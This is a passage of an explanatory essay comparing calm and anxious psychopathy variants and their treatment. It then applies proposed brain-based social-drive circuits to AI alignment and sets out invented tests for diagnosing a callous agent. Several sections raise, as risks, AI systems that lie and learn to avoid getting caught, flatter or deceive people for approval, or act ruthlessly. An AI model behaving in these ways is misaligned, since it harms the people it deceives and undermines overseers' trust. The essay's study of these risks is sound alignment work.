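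Kimonis, who co-wrote the paper, developed the adapted therapy to target the causes of primary CU traits, so her model might lead us to expect that it would suit the calm children better. But Fleming and colleagues predicted that the anxious children would do better, citing Karpman and Porter's old expectation that secondary cases are more treatable. The two-route view can therefore be used to predict either result.

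| Outcome, from parents' ratings | Primary (28) | Secondary (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conduct problems before treatment | 168 | 191 |
| Frequency of conduct problems during treatment | Improved | Improved faster |
| Frequency of conduct problems three months later | Kept the gains | Lost some of the gains |
| Aggressive behaviour | Improved and kept the gains | Improved faster and kept the gains |
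| CU traits before treatment | 35.8 | 39.1 |
| Below the cut-off for high CU traits at follow-up, among those who finished | 58% | 36% |
| Families who dropped out | 6 | 5 |

The anxious children also improved faster in defiant and irritable behaviour, then lost some of that improvement. Fleming and colleagues think the last part of the therapy may have confused their parents, who had first learned to withdraw attention from tantrums and later to respond to their child's emotions. If parents sometimes comforted a child in the middle of a tantrum, they may have rewarded it. An anxious child has more outbursts, so this would happen more often.

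The relapse may be smaller than it appears. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve, and a quadratic curve that falls steeply and then levels off must eventually turn upwards. At follow-up, 73% of the secondary children who had finished treatment (about 8 of 11) were in the normal range for defiant behaviour, compared with 84% of the primary children (about 16 of 19).

The faster improvement is also hard to interpret because the anxious children started with worse behaviour, and people with extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time, even without treatment. Fleming and colleagues say a future study would need an untreated group to rule out this effect, called regression to the mean.

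The most important result for the two-route view is the change in callousness. CU scores fell by about 0.14 points a week in the primary group and 0.16 in the secondary group, and the difference wasn't significant. But the study was too small to show that the rates were equal. Its 95% confidence interval includes the anxious children improving anywhere from half as fast to almost twice as fast as the calm ones.

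Neither group improved significantly in emotional empathy, which is odd if their callousness really fell. Fleming and colleagues blame the empathy questionnaire, which other researchers have criticised. Alternatively, the parents, who knew their child had been treated, may have given better ratings because the child was easier to live with.

About half of the children came from a randomized trial that offered other families standard Parent-Child Interaction Therapy. Fleming and colleagues excluded those families, and the trial was too small to compare the variants. Their study therefore shows how calm and anxious children fared in one treatment, but not whether either group would have done better in another.

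### Treating adult offenders

Claims that anxious psychopaths are easier to treat still rest mainly on theory. *What should be done with antisocial personality disorder*, a 2010 review, suggests that anxious psychopaths may respond better because they seem able to form a working relationship with a therapist. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest treating anxiety, poor emotional control or trauma in anxious callous children, and giving calm ones longer and more intensive treatment for CU traits. These are sensible ideas to test, but the team inferred them from twin data and existing theory, and heritability can't show which treatment works.

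The prison studies conflict. Olver, Sewall and colleagues (2015), in *A cluster analytic examination and external validation of psychopathic offender subtypes*, divided 314 Canadian prisoners with high PCL-R scores into a primary and a secondary group. The secondary men tended to change more on the problems that treatment targeted. But greater change in a violence reduction programme was associated with significantly less violent reoffending only among the primary men.

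Sewall and Olver (2018), in *Sexual offender treatment outcomes among psychopathy subtypes*, found the reverse in 86 sexual offenders with high PCL-R scores. Change during treatment predicted less violent reoffending in the "aggressive" group but not in the "classic" group, which is closer to the primary type. The two groups were equally likely to finish treatment and changed by similar amounts.

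A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Suppose the link between change and reoffending is 0.30 in one group and 0.20 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.12. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. If there were no real difference, we might expect two opposite patterns.

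Both studies also grouped men by PCL-R facets, not anxiety, so we can learn little from either about Adam and Ben. Both tested whether men who changed more reoffended less, not whether treatment worked. Olver, Lewis and Wong (2013), in *Risk reduction treatment of high-risk psychopathic offenders*, found that men with higher scores on the emotional facet changed less. The link between change and violent reoffending weakened when the researchers accounted for that facet. Some of the men who changed most may have been less callous to begin with.

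Dropout also makes treatment results hard to interpret. *Treatment responsiveness of replicated psychopathy profiles* (2018) sorted 190 violent offenders into four groups. Men with the prototypical psychopathic profile were more likely to leave treatment, but those who stayed progressed much like the other groups. The treatment may suit such men if they can be persuaded to stay, or it may be that only the most cooperative ones stayed.

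### Matching the training to the problem

In *Altering the Cognitive-Affective Dysfunctions of Psychopathic and Externalizing Offender Subtypes*, Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2015) tested two computer training programmes on male prisoners. They selected men with high scores on PCL-R Factor 2, the unstable and antisocial part of the checklist, and split them at the median Factor 1 score, calling the upper half "psychopathy" and the lower half "externalizing". They then randomly assigned men from each half to one of the programmes, for an hour a week over six weeks.

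One programme had the men practise noticing things outside the main task, such as a change of rules or the emotion in a face. Joseph Newman's theory is that psychopathic men overlook such information when pursuing a goal. The other had them practise self-control under discomfort or temptation, for instance by holding their breath. The men did five different laboratory tasks before and after the training.

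| Group | Change after attention training | Change after self-control training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | +0.31 | −0.15 |
| Externalizing | −0.43 | +0.19 |

Each group did better with the training meant for it, and the interaction between group and training was highly significant among the 103 men in the analysis. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues suggest that the other group's training may have made the externalizing men worse. However, the scores are standardized, so zero probably means the average change in the sample, and a man below zero may have improved less than average. On the two tasks chosen to measure the externalizing men's own problem, their results didn't differ significantly between the two programmes.

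The study's design is much better than that of the other treatment studies, but the externalizing men weren't the secondary variant. The researchers chose them for being less callous than the psychopathy group, and Ben's high Factor 1 score would have put him in that group with Adam. The study also didn't measure whether anyone became less callous or behaved better outside the laboratory.

### Violence, reoffending and self-harm

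Even without treatment, the variants might behave differently later on. The anxious group seems more violent in custody. *Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood* describes a study of incarcerated boys with high CU traits in which 92% of the anxious boys were violent in detention, compared with 69.4% of the calm boys. Angry responses to provocation made up 82% of the anxious boys' violent incidents and 54% of the calm boys'. But a study of high-risk girls found no difference between the variants in relational aggression, which means hurting people through their friendships and reputations.

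Kimonis argues that services should concentrate on the secondary variant because of its higher risk. That is reasonable if an effective treatment exists, since people at high risk have more to gain from it, but high risk doesn't make them easier to treat.

The difference in violence may not continue after release. In *Criminal Histories and Rates of Recidivism Among Two Subtypes of Psychopathic Individuals*, Weaver, Dargis and colleagues (2022) compared psychopathic men from state prisons who had high or low levels of negative emotion. This measure is closer to the anxiety definition than PCL-R facets are. The two groups didn't differ in past crimes or in reoffending, violent or otherwise. Olver, Sewall and colleagues also found few differences in reoffending. The secondary group in their study committed more sexual violence, but existing risk factors largely explained this.

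Ben may simply face more provocation in prison than outside, and prisons also record incidents that would never lead to a criminal charge.

Anxious callous children tend to have more anxiety and depression when they are older, which Fleming and colleagues describe as the most consistent finding of studies that followed the two variants. This is weak evidence for two routes, because anxious children who aren't callous are also at risk of later anxiety.

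The evidence on self-harm is even less direct. *Non-Suicidal Self-Injury Among Incarcerated Adolescents* cites research in which adolescents who repeatedly injured themselves scored higher on harm avoidance, a tendency to worry and avoid danger, than those who didn't. Ben might therefore be at greater risk than Adam, but this inference is based on temperament rather than a direct comparison of the variants.

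### Whether people stay in the same variant

It isn't clear which treatment the two-route view would recommend for a boy who is anxious now but calm a few months later. Fleming and colleagues cite evidence that the combination of CU traits and anxiety is moderately stable from as early as age three. Most other studies have followed callousness or anxiety separately, not the variants.

Psychopathic traits are fairly stable over a year but less so over a decade. *Stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in at-risk adolescents* followed 162 institutionalised adolescents for about 11 months. Roughly 70% showed no reliable change, 15% improved and 15% got worse. In *Long-term stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in former at-risk adolescents*, about a third of 203 people had improved substantially after ten years. The researchers had tried to reach 511, and those who replied may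 have been doing better than the rest.

People who score high on psychopathy may change the most. *Psychopathy in the Transition to Adulthood*, a dissertation, reassessed 94 of 355 young male offenders after six to eight years and found that high initial scores were particularly unstable. Regression to the mean would explain some of this. The dissertation also suggests that features of the secondary variant may add to the instability, which would fit the idea that Ben's callousness is a response to circumstances that can change.

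Combinations of problems can be especially short-lived. *Direct Aggression and Generalized Anxiety in Adolescence* sorted adolescents into types and estimated that 70% of the anxious type would be in the same type four years later, compared with 49% of the aggressive type and only 14% of a type that appears to combine the two. The study measured aggression rather than callousness, but it gives reason to doubt that a single assessment at 14 can identify a lasting secondary variant.

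Anxiety can also rise along with callousness. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* surveyed 2,038 adolescents twice, a year apart, and found that those whose CU traits and conduct problems increased also became more anxious. A calm boy who had become callous by the primary route could therefore move into the secondary group if his life went badly and he became anxious.

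### A trial that could answer the question

To find out whether anxiety changes which treatment works, researchers would have to randomly assign both calm and anxious callous children to two treatments. Families in both treatments could receive the same basic parent training. Half the children would then practise noticing and responding to other people's distress, and the other half would get trauma treatment and help controlling their emotions, over the same number of sessions. An untreated waiting-list group would show how much children improve on their own.

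The researchers should measure anxiety at least twice before assigning anyone, and check records of maltreatment as well as asking parents. They should match the calm and anxious groups on initial callousness. Teachers and observers who don't know which treatment a child received should rate callousness. The follow-up should last well beyond three months, because some of the gains in Sydney had apparently faded by then.

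The main result would be a difference between differences:

Interaction = (emotion training − trauma treatment, for calm children) − (emotion training − trauma treatment, for anxious children)

With the invented figures at the start of the section, this is (8 − 4) − (4 − 8) = 8 if anxiety changes which treatment works, and (8 − 8) − (4 − 4) = 0 if anxiety only predicts outcome.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Sydney study. If each group did better by 0.3 standard deviations with the treatment matched to it, the trial would need about 350 children, divided equally among the four combinations of group and treatment, to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. If only the anxious children benefited from matching, it would need about 1,400. The waiting list and dropouts would increase both numbers.

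A clear crossing pattern in callousness would be strong evidence that different things keep the two groups callous. It wouldn't prove that they became callous in different ways, because Ben might need help with trauma before he could concentrate on anything else. The researchers could check this by giving some of the anxious children trauma treatment first and emotion training afterwards. If trauma treatment alone restored a boy's concern for others, his capacity for it had probably survived. If it only calmed him, and he began to care after the emotion training, his anxiety had been hindering treatment of a problem much like Adam's.

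## Which parts of an artificial social drive could fail

Psychologists have to infer from Adam's and Ben's behaviour what each man lacks. Some AI safety researchers study psychopathy because engineers may one day face a similar problem with a machine. The engineers would have written the machine's basic motives, but they could struggle to find out why it didn't care about people.

The worry is mostly about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and chooses by algorithms like those of the human brain. It would learn by reinforcement: it would try things, receive numbers called rewards, and become more likely to repeat whatever earned high ones. The code that calculates these numbers is the reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on such systems, considers the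 choice of reward function by far the best opportunity programmers would have to influence the AI's motives. They could easily reward it for making money, but nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make it care about people.

Byrnes thinks the human brain has a reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that some of its other innate drives lead people to care about each other. He hopes engineers can borrow from these social drives, the parts of the reward function that respond to other people and their feelings. He would leave some out, such as those that produce bloodlust or teenage angst. The same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine that never had a human body or childhood.

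### A proposed circuit for sympathy

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) suggests how the brain might produce sympathy. Byrnes locates the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes build, but people learn everything they know about neighbours, savings and broken wrists during their lives. The brainstem therefore has no built-in way to recognise the thought "my neighbour is in pain". His proposed circuit uses four parts to get around this problem.

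The first part is a signal that one is thinking of a person. Innate detectors turn it on in response to faces, voices or a human way of walking. The brain also learns which thoughts usually accompany the signal, so thinking about an absent friend can turn it on too, much as people get jumpy when told there is a spider behind them.

The next part is a readout of the other person's feelings. Throughout life, the brain learns which of its thoughts go with its own pleasure and displeasure. When the person signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any thought of pain in that moment is likely to be about the other person, and the brain can respond to that person's pain using what it learned from its own.

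A friend-or-enemy setting in the observer's brain then determines how her feelings affect the observer. If she is classed as a friend, her pain feels bad to the observer and her pleasure feels good, and if she is classed as an enemy, the reverse is true.

Finally, bodily arousal adjusts the strength of the response. Arousal jumps briefly when someone notices a person who matters to them. A man may feel equally friendly towards his neighbour and his boss, but he will probably react more strongly to his boss's moods because more depends on them.

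Byrnes explains the circuit in words and diagrams. A simple way to put the parts together is to multiply them:

Reward = person signal × her feeling × friend setting × arousal

Suppose a man twists his neighbour's wrist and she is in pain, which we can score as −8 on a scale from −10 to 10. The person signal is either 0 or 1, the friend setting runs from −1 (enemy) to 1 (friend), and normal arousal is 1. These numbers are invented:

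| Man | Person signal | Her feeling, as he reads it | Friend setting | Arousal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | −8 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Hardly aroused | 1 | −8 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Sees her as an enemy | 1 | −8 | −0.5 | 1 | +4 |
| Doesn't see her as a person | 0 | −8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thinks she is fine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The typical man finds this very unpleasant and lets go. The man who is hardly aroused finds it only slightly unpleasant, which is not enough to outweigh getting her savings. The man who sees her as an enemy gets some satisfaction from hurting her and may do it again.

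Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, divides the circuit's effects into four kinds of reward, depending on the friend-or-enemy setting and on whether the other person is thinking about oneself:

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

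Approval Reward needs no additional mechanism. People respond strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact with me is usually thinking about me. If I often notice that person's pleasure at those moments, I will learn to want their good opinion.

All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes is fairly confident about the innate detectors and the learning that extends them, but he calls his examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the brain the friend-or-enemy setting is, and can only guess where the person signal is. He cites an experiment in which rats freed only the trapped rats they felt friendly towards, which fits the proposed circuit. But he points out that rats might help each other for a simpler reason, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of happy rats.

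### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Byrnes lists five reasons why Sympathy Reward might not respond properly to someone's suffering. Any of them could have operated in the neighbour's house:

1. The robber isn't thinking about her. He is searching a drawer and doesn't take in her cry.
2. He is thinking about her, but not as a person. To him she is an obstacle between himself and the door.
3. He sees her as an enemy, perhaps because she has threatened to call the police.
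4. He sees her as unimportant, which weakens his sympathy without removing it.
5. He believes she is all right. He tells himself that she has plenty of money and that wrists heal.

None of these requires a broken circuit, and a working one gives people a motive to bring them about. Sympathy Reward makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and people can stop the unpleasantness by helping or by looking away. Helping may be slow, expensive or impossible, while looking away is quick and usually easy. People can also talk themselves into believing that the sufferer deserves it, doesn't matter or is really fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and connects the habit of looking away with compassion fatigue.

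He is more puzzled that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He explains this partly by Approval Reward, since people enjoy thinking of themselves as someone others would admire for their compassion. Anxiety can also pull a person's attention back to something they would rather ignore. Love may help, as may a general drive to think about and spend time with other people.

An artificial agent with Sympathy Reward alone would have none of these counterweights. If engineers found it ignoring people in distress and responded by strengthening its sympathy, noticing distress would become more unpleasant for it, and it might learn to look away even more.

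### Comparing the parts with the two variants

Any match between these faults and Adam and Ben is conjecture, not something Byrnes has found. Weak arousal or a missing circuit would look like the primary variant. An enemy setting that is too easily triggered, or a learned habit of looking away, would look more like the secondary variant. Byrnes has speculated that low arousal causes what people usually call sociopathy, and that antisocial personality disorder also includes a second group with something like an anger disorder. But he hasn't tested either idea, and he doesn't separate his groups by anxiety.

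| Possible fault | Variant it resembles | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arousal | Primary | Weak sweating and startle responses | Normal sweating when money is at stake |
| Missing circuit | Primary | Unresponsive to others from early on | Doesn't explain poor avoidance of electric shocks |
| Enemy setting | Secondary | Strong bodily responses; anger when provoked | Little evidence that they enjoy other people's pain |
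| Learned avoidance | Secondary | Emotional numbing in some maltreated young people | More attention to distress than the primary variant |

Weak arousal has one clear advantage as an explanation of Adam. Byrnes suggests that it would weaken social rewards but leave drives such as hunger at normal strength. In Schmauk's maze experiment, calm psychopaths cared about losing money but not about the experimenter's disapproval, as we would expect if Approval Reward were weak. However, they were also poor at avoiding electric shocks, which are not a social punishment. In another version of Byrnes's idea, arousal makes everything good feel better and everything bad feel worse. That could explain the poor shock avoidance, but it makes it less clear why callousness should be the main result.

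One fault could also cause another. Byrnes imagines a woman who reacts so weakly to people that she may not turn towards someone at the edge of her vision. Her sympathy would then rarely be triggered. This would fit the detained boys with the primary variant, who attended less readily to pictures of distress, but it would be hard to distinguish from a fault in the person signal itself.

An enemy setting would explain how Ben can react strongly to his neighbour's cry without feeling sorry for her. A boy whose stepfather beats him for years might learn to treat anyone who raises their voice as an enemy. But the circuit would then make her pain satisfying to him. The studies of the secondary variant report plenty of aggression, which can come from fear and doesn't show that the aggressor enjoys his victim's pain.

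Learned avoidance resembles the process in Kerig's theory of acquired callousness, although her theory is mainly about the child's own fear and sadness. Byrnes's readout suggests how the avoidance might spread to other people's feelings, because in his model the brain interprets their pain using what it has learned from its own. If Ben learned to ignore his own distress, he might also have trouble responding to someone else's.

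In the experiment on detained boys, the secondary group paid more attention to distress, which counts against this. But the experiment measured only the first moment, so anxiety may still draw a boy's attention to a crying child before he shuts the child out. A theory with this many adjustable parts can explain almost any result afterwards, though, so each variant's resemblance to some fault is weak evidence that the circuit exists.

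The comparison is useful to engineers even if it turns out to be wrong about people, because the same repair could have opposite effects on two callous machines. In the invented example above, doubling arousal would change the hardly aroused agent's reward for hurting people from −0.8 to −1.6, so it would mind hurting them slightly more. The same change would double the hostile agent's reward for cruelty, from +4 to +8.

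### Berg's two faults

In 2022, the researcher Cameron Berg looked for laboratory tasks on which psychopaths differ from other people, and concluded that engineers should never build an agent with either of two faults. He calls these faults features of "primary" and "secondary" psychopathy, but he uses those words for the two PCL-R factors, not for calm and anxious people.

The first fault Berg describes is a failure to take other people's perspectives automatically. He relies on a 2018 experiment by Drayton and colleagues with 106 male prisoners. Each man looked at pictures of a human figure and some dots, and in some pictures the figure couldn't see all the dots. People asked how many dots they can see usually answer more slowly if the figure sees a different number, because they can't help taking in its point of view. The higher a man's PCL-R score, the less this difference slowed him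 down. But when the men had to report how many dots the figure saw, high scorers were no less distracted than low scorers by what they saw themselves.

Berg infers that psychopaths can consider other people when it is useful to them, while most people do it whether they want to or not. He thinks this makes it much easier for psychopaths to manipulate and hurt others.

The other fault is a failure to learn from punishment. In a 2004 experiment by Blair and colleagues, people saw eight numbers, ten times each, and chose whether to press a key. Pressing gained points for four numbers and lost points for the other four, in amounts from 1 to 2,000. Psychopaths learned to press for the winning numbers as well as the other participants did, and did so more reliably when the gain was larger. But they kept pressing for the losing numbers more often than the others, and larger losses didn't make them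 more careful.

Berg attributes this second fault to "secondary" psychopathy, but in experiments by Lykken and by Newman and colleagues it was more typical of calm psychopaths. Readers who take Berg's labels as names for the variants will therefore attribute Adam's problem to Ben.

Berg would prevent the first fault by training an AI to predict how each possible action would affect people and making it use these predictions in every decision, with no way to turn them off. He is less sure how to prevent the second, because most reinforcement learning combines gains and losses into one number, whereas he thinks the brain handles them with largely separate systems.

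Byrnes replied to Berg that using words like "deficit" and "impaired" assumes too much. If most people enjoy scary films and one man doesn't, nothing in his brain has to be broken. Similarly, a psychopath who keeps losing points may just mind losing them less than other people, or may be having more fun pressing the key. On this view, psychopaths have the same traits as everyone else, but to unusual degrees.

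Byrnes applies the same reasoning to perspective-taking. Perhaps most people get into the habit of imagining what others think because they find it rewarding, and psychopaths don't get into the habit because they don't find it rewarding. In that case, unusual motives cause the weak perspective-taking, rather than the reverse.

Byrnes also doubts that punishment teaches people to care. Parents want their children to be happy, but not because somebody once punished them for wanting otherwise. He predicts that a psychopath brought up entirely with rewards would still be a psychopath.

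If Byrnes is right, an AI that constantly predicts people's feelings could still be callous, and might simply be better at conning people. Berg would reply that his design also penalizes actions that upset people. But nobody knows how to write that part, and Berg doesn't explain in his proposal where the penalty would come from.

### Whether callousness is the default

Adam seems unusual because most people mind hurting others. By contrast, Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) that brain-like AGI would be callous unless its programmers did something special to prevent it.

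He argues that an AI that founds successful companies or makes scientific discoveries can't be choosing its actions at random. It might be searching for the actions that best achieve some goal, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed to do. Such a search uses any method that works, including lying, unless the goal rules it out. Even a harmless-sounding rule can go wrong. If programmers punish the system when they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught.

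Alternatively, the AI might be imitating people. Byrnes thinks this is why language models, the systems behind chatbots, aren't ruthless by default, since they learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and most people aren't ruthless. One reader objected that developers increasingly train these models by reinforcement, and that a model that starts by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it becomes more capable. Byrnes answers that the influence of imitation would fade as a system kept learning for itself. Neither has direct evidence about such a system, but the objection is serious because, if it is right, developers could build an AI that cares about others without first understanding how that concern works.

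Millidge (2023) makes a more basic objection in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. A brain or an AI that learns to predict its own rewards will apply those predictions to similar situations. Watching someone else get hurt is a bit like getting hurt, so it should feel a bit bad even without a special circuit.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes (2024) replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are more alike, such as tofu and feta. Suppose that seeing a friend eat chocolate makes me expect to taste it. When I don't, my brain corrects its prediction. After enough corrections, seeing my friend eat chocolate should no longer make me expect the taste.

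Millidge and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether this basic capacity would last without help. Millidge accepts that evolution may have shaped it in humans, and that what an AI does with it would depend on the AI's rewards and training. The correction argument gives Byrnes the better case here, at least for a system that keeps learning, because learning should remove an accidental response that never predicts a real reward.

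### Giving machines something to lose

Some neuroscientists think machines lack concern for others because they have nothing at stake. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) proposes making machines vulnerable as a basis for empathy. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes an earlier version of the idea by Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man, in which a robot would monitor internal variables that represent its health and try to keep them in balance. Damasio, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, says an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

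An artificial social drive requires that the machine be vulnerable and that harm to other people affect it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested these requirements separately in simulations. In the simplest one, one agent controls all the food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent is either full or hungry, and a full agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry unless it is fed.

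The agent was rewarded for reducing its distress score, which was 0.05 when the agent was full and 3.0 when it was hungry. Some versions of the simulation added half of the partner's score to the agent's own. When a full agent passes food to a hungry partner, it has a 10% chance of going hungry, which raises its expected distress by about 0.29. Without the partner's distress in its score, the agent therefore only loses by sharing. When the partner's distress is included, sharing is worthwhile because feeding the partner also removes about 1.47 points.

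| Version | Can the agent see whether its partner is hungry? | Does its partner's distress count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely shares |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shares often, including when its partner is full |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Shares mainly when its partner is hungry |

The agent with cognitive empathy is a simple version of Adam. It detected exactly when its partner was starving but kept eating. This supports Byrnes's point against Berg that predicting other people's feelings isn't enough. All four agents could go hungry, so vulnerability wasn't enough either.

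Yoshida and Man also built something like Byrnes's readout. Each agent's inner state produced an outward expression, and the agent learned to infer its own state from its expressions. It could then use the same skill to infer its partner's state. The agents learned to share here too, provided that the partner's distress affected them. But they could not look away or decide that the partner was an enemy. The experiment therefore shows that coupling can produce helpful behaviour, but it does not test whether the coupling would survive in an agent with a motive to escape it.

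Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that concern for others could develop without built-in coupling. A machine that can be damaged and can die has reason to keep its options open. Other agents can rescue it, share information and do things it can't do alone, so over a long enough period it benefits from keeping them in good condition. The machine may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

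Yoshida and Man's results are discouraging for this idea. In one of their simulations, both agents could look for food, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. They had a reason to look after each other, yet helpful behaviour appeared only with coupling. However, accidents were rare, with a 1 in 2,000 chance at each step, and a richer world might reward cooperation more.

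A bigger problem is that this kind of care depends on needing people, so a machine that could repair itself and do everything humans do would have much less reason to protect them. Being vulnerable also doesn't guarantee concern for others. On the two-route view, Ben's vulnerability is part of how he became callous.

### Too much sympathy

An alternative is to build Sympathy Reward directly, which is roughly what coupling does. Byrnes thinks that a powerful AI with strong Sympathy Reward and no other social drive would also be ruthless. It would be the opposite of callous in one sense, but it would try to produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, whether or not people wanted its help. It might keep everyone permanently drugged, or replace humanity with something that could feel more pleasure.

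Byrnes thinks Approval Reward restrains this tendency in humans by leading people to follow norms, respect others' wishes and take pride in being honest. Someone moved only by sympathy might slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people wouldn't, partly because they know the friend would object and partly because they don't want to be the sort of person who drugs a friend.

Approval Reward has its own faults. An AI that wanted approval might flatter people, deceive them or alter their brains so that they admired it more. Byrnes long wondered whether Approval Reward keeps people honest only because they might get caught, in which case it would fail in an AI clever enough to avoid being caught. He now thinks pride in being honest could survive without any risk of discovery, but only if engineers set the system up correctly.

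Engineers would also have to make a design decision for each part of the circuit, including what counts as a person. If the detector is too narrow, the AI will ignore some people's suffering, and if it is too broad, the AI may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would leave out the enemy setting so that the AI never enjoyed anyone's pain. But he worries that an AI without human emotions such as spite might misread people who have them, because the readout relies on the AI's own feelings to interpret other people's. Engineers could instead let the AI watch videos of people, find the concepts it forms for their emotions, and connect those concepts to the reward function.

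Anyone building such a machine would also have to decide how strong to make its sympathy. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that there should be a workable range, since very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive. Its author, Byrnes, doesn't know where that range lies and admits the argument isn't airtight. Human experience is a limited guide, because no person with unusually strong or weak sympathy has ever had the power he expects these machines to have.

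## How tests could tell one failure from another

Suppose engineers build an agent with a social drive and then catch it emptying people's savings accounts. To repair the drive they need to know which part of it failed, and they can't work that out from the thefts alone. The following illustration uses invented numbers and the circuit that Byrnes proposed, with a letter for each part:

R = g × s × a × v

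R is the sympathy reward. The agent either registers the victim as a person (g = 1) or doesn't (g = 0), and it treats the victim as a friend (s = 1) or an enemy (s = −1). Its arousal is a, and v is how it thinks the victim feels (0 for fine, −1 for suffering). Emptying the account earns 2 points, and leaving it alone earns none. The agent steals if 2 + R is above zero.

A working agent has g = 1, s = 1, a = 3 and v = −1, so R is −3. The theft is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent does not steal from the account.

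Now we break one part at a time. If the agent doesn't register the victim as a person, R is 0 and the theft is worth 2. If it treats the victim as an enemy, R is +3 and the theft is worth 5. If its arousal is only 0.2, the theft is worth 1.8. If it thinks the victim feels fine, the theft is worth 2.

In a fifth agent, every part works, but the agent has learned not to think about the victim while it steals. Nothing triggers its sympathy, so the theft is also worth 2 points to it. If it thought about the victim, the theft would be worth −1 and it would have to give up the money.

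All five agents steal, and three of them value the theft equally, even though one doesn't recognise a person, one thinks the person is fine, and one doesn't look but would care if it did.

### Five tests

Engineers could copy the agent, put each copy in the same situation and change one thing. Psychologists can't do this with Adam and Ben, who would remember the previous test. The engineers could:

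1. remove the payoff, so that the victim still loses the money but the agent gains nothing
2. choose a different victim, who has never given the agent any trouble
3. tell the agent outright, in a way it believes, that the theft makes the victim suffer
4. make the harm to the victim 15 times worse (v = −15)
5. prevent the agent from looking away, perhaps by keeping the victim in its working memory while it decides

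The table gives the value of the theft to each agent, which steals if the number is positive.

| Agent | No change | No payoff | Different victim | Feelings stated | Harm 15 times worse | Can't look away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −43 | −1 |
| Doesn't register a person | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sees an enemy | 5 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 47 | 5 |
| Weak arousal | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −1 | 1.8 |
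| Thinks the victim is fine | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks away | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Only the agent that sees an enemy still favours the theft when there is nothing to gain. Three others have exactly zero preference either way, so they might ruin someone because it was slightly quicker. Good behaviour when there is no reason to behave badly is therefore weak evidence of concern.

Four of the agents each stop stealing in one of the other tests. The agent that doesn't register a person doesn't stop in any of them, so engineers would have to identify it by elimination. Karpman identified primary psychopaths in much the same way, with the same risk of missing another cause.

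Testing the agent with different kinds of victims would help distinguish these failures. If the agent detects people by their faces and voices, it might ignore someone it knows only as an account number. In that case, showing it a video of the account holder would change g from 0 to 1, and the agent would stop. If no victim makes any difference, the whole detector may be missing.

Engineers could also vary the payoff to find the point at which each agent starts to steal. The working agent steals for anything above 3 points, and the weakly aroused one for anything above 0.2. The agent that sees an enemy would give up almost 3 points of its own to hurt the victim. Engineers could use these thresholds to detect partial faults too. An agent with arousal of 1.9 steals for 2 points, like the other faulty agents, but it has more than half of the normal concern.

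But even the working agent will steal if the reward is high enough. If the theft earns 4 points instead of 2, its net value is 4 − 3 = 1. To interpret a test with "higher stakes", we need to know whether the agent had more to gain or the victim had more to lose.

The tests also assume that the agent knows what it is doing. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that if Alice doesn't know Bob is suffering, or is abroad and can't help, her failure to help is almost no evidence about her sympathy. He also thinks people give a lot of credit for visible anguish, even when it doesn't solve the sufferer's problem. Engineers should therefore score what the agent does with the money, regardless of how sorry it sounds.

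### Matching the repair to the fault

The obvious way to treat a callous agent is to strengthen its sympathy. Doubling R doesn't stop any of the five from stealing:

| Fault | Value of the theft | After doubling sympathy | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't register a person | 2 | 2 | Make the detector recognise more people |
| Sees an enemy | 5 | 8 | Remove the enemy setting |
| Weak arousal | 1.8 | 1.6 | Raise arousal above 2 |
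| Thinks the victim is fine | 2 | 2 | Improve how it reads feelings |
| Looks away | 2 | 2 | Block looking away, or reward attention |

Strengthening sympathy is the right kind of repair only for weak arousal, and even then the engineers would have to multiply it by more than ten. Stronger sympathy makes the hostile agent worse. These agents plainly need different repairs, though psychologists haven't shown that calm and anxious callous children need different treatments.

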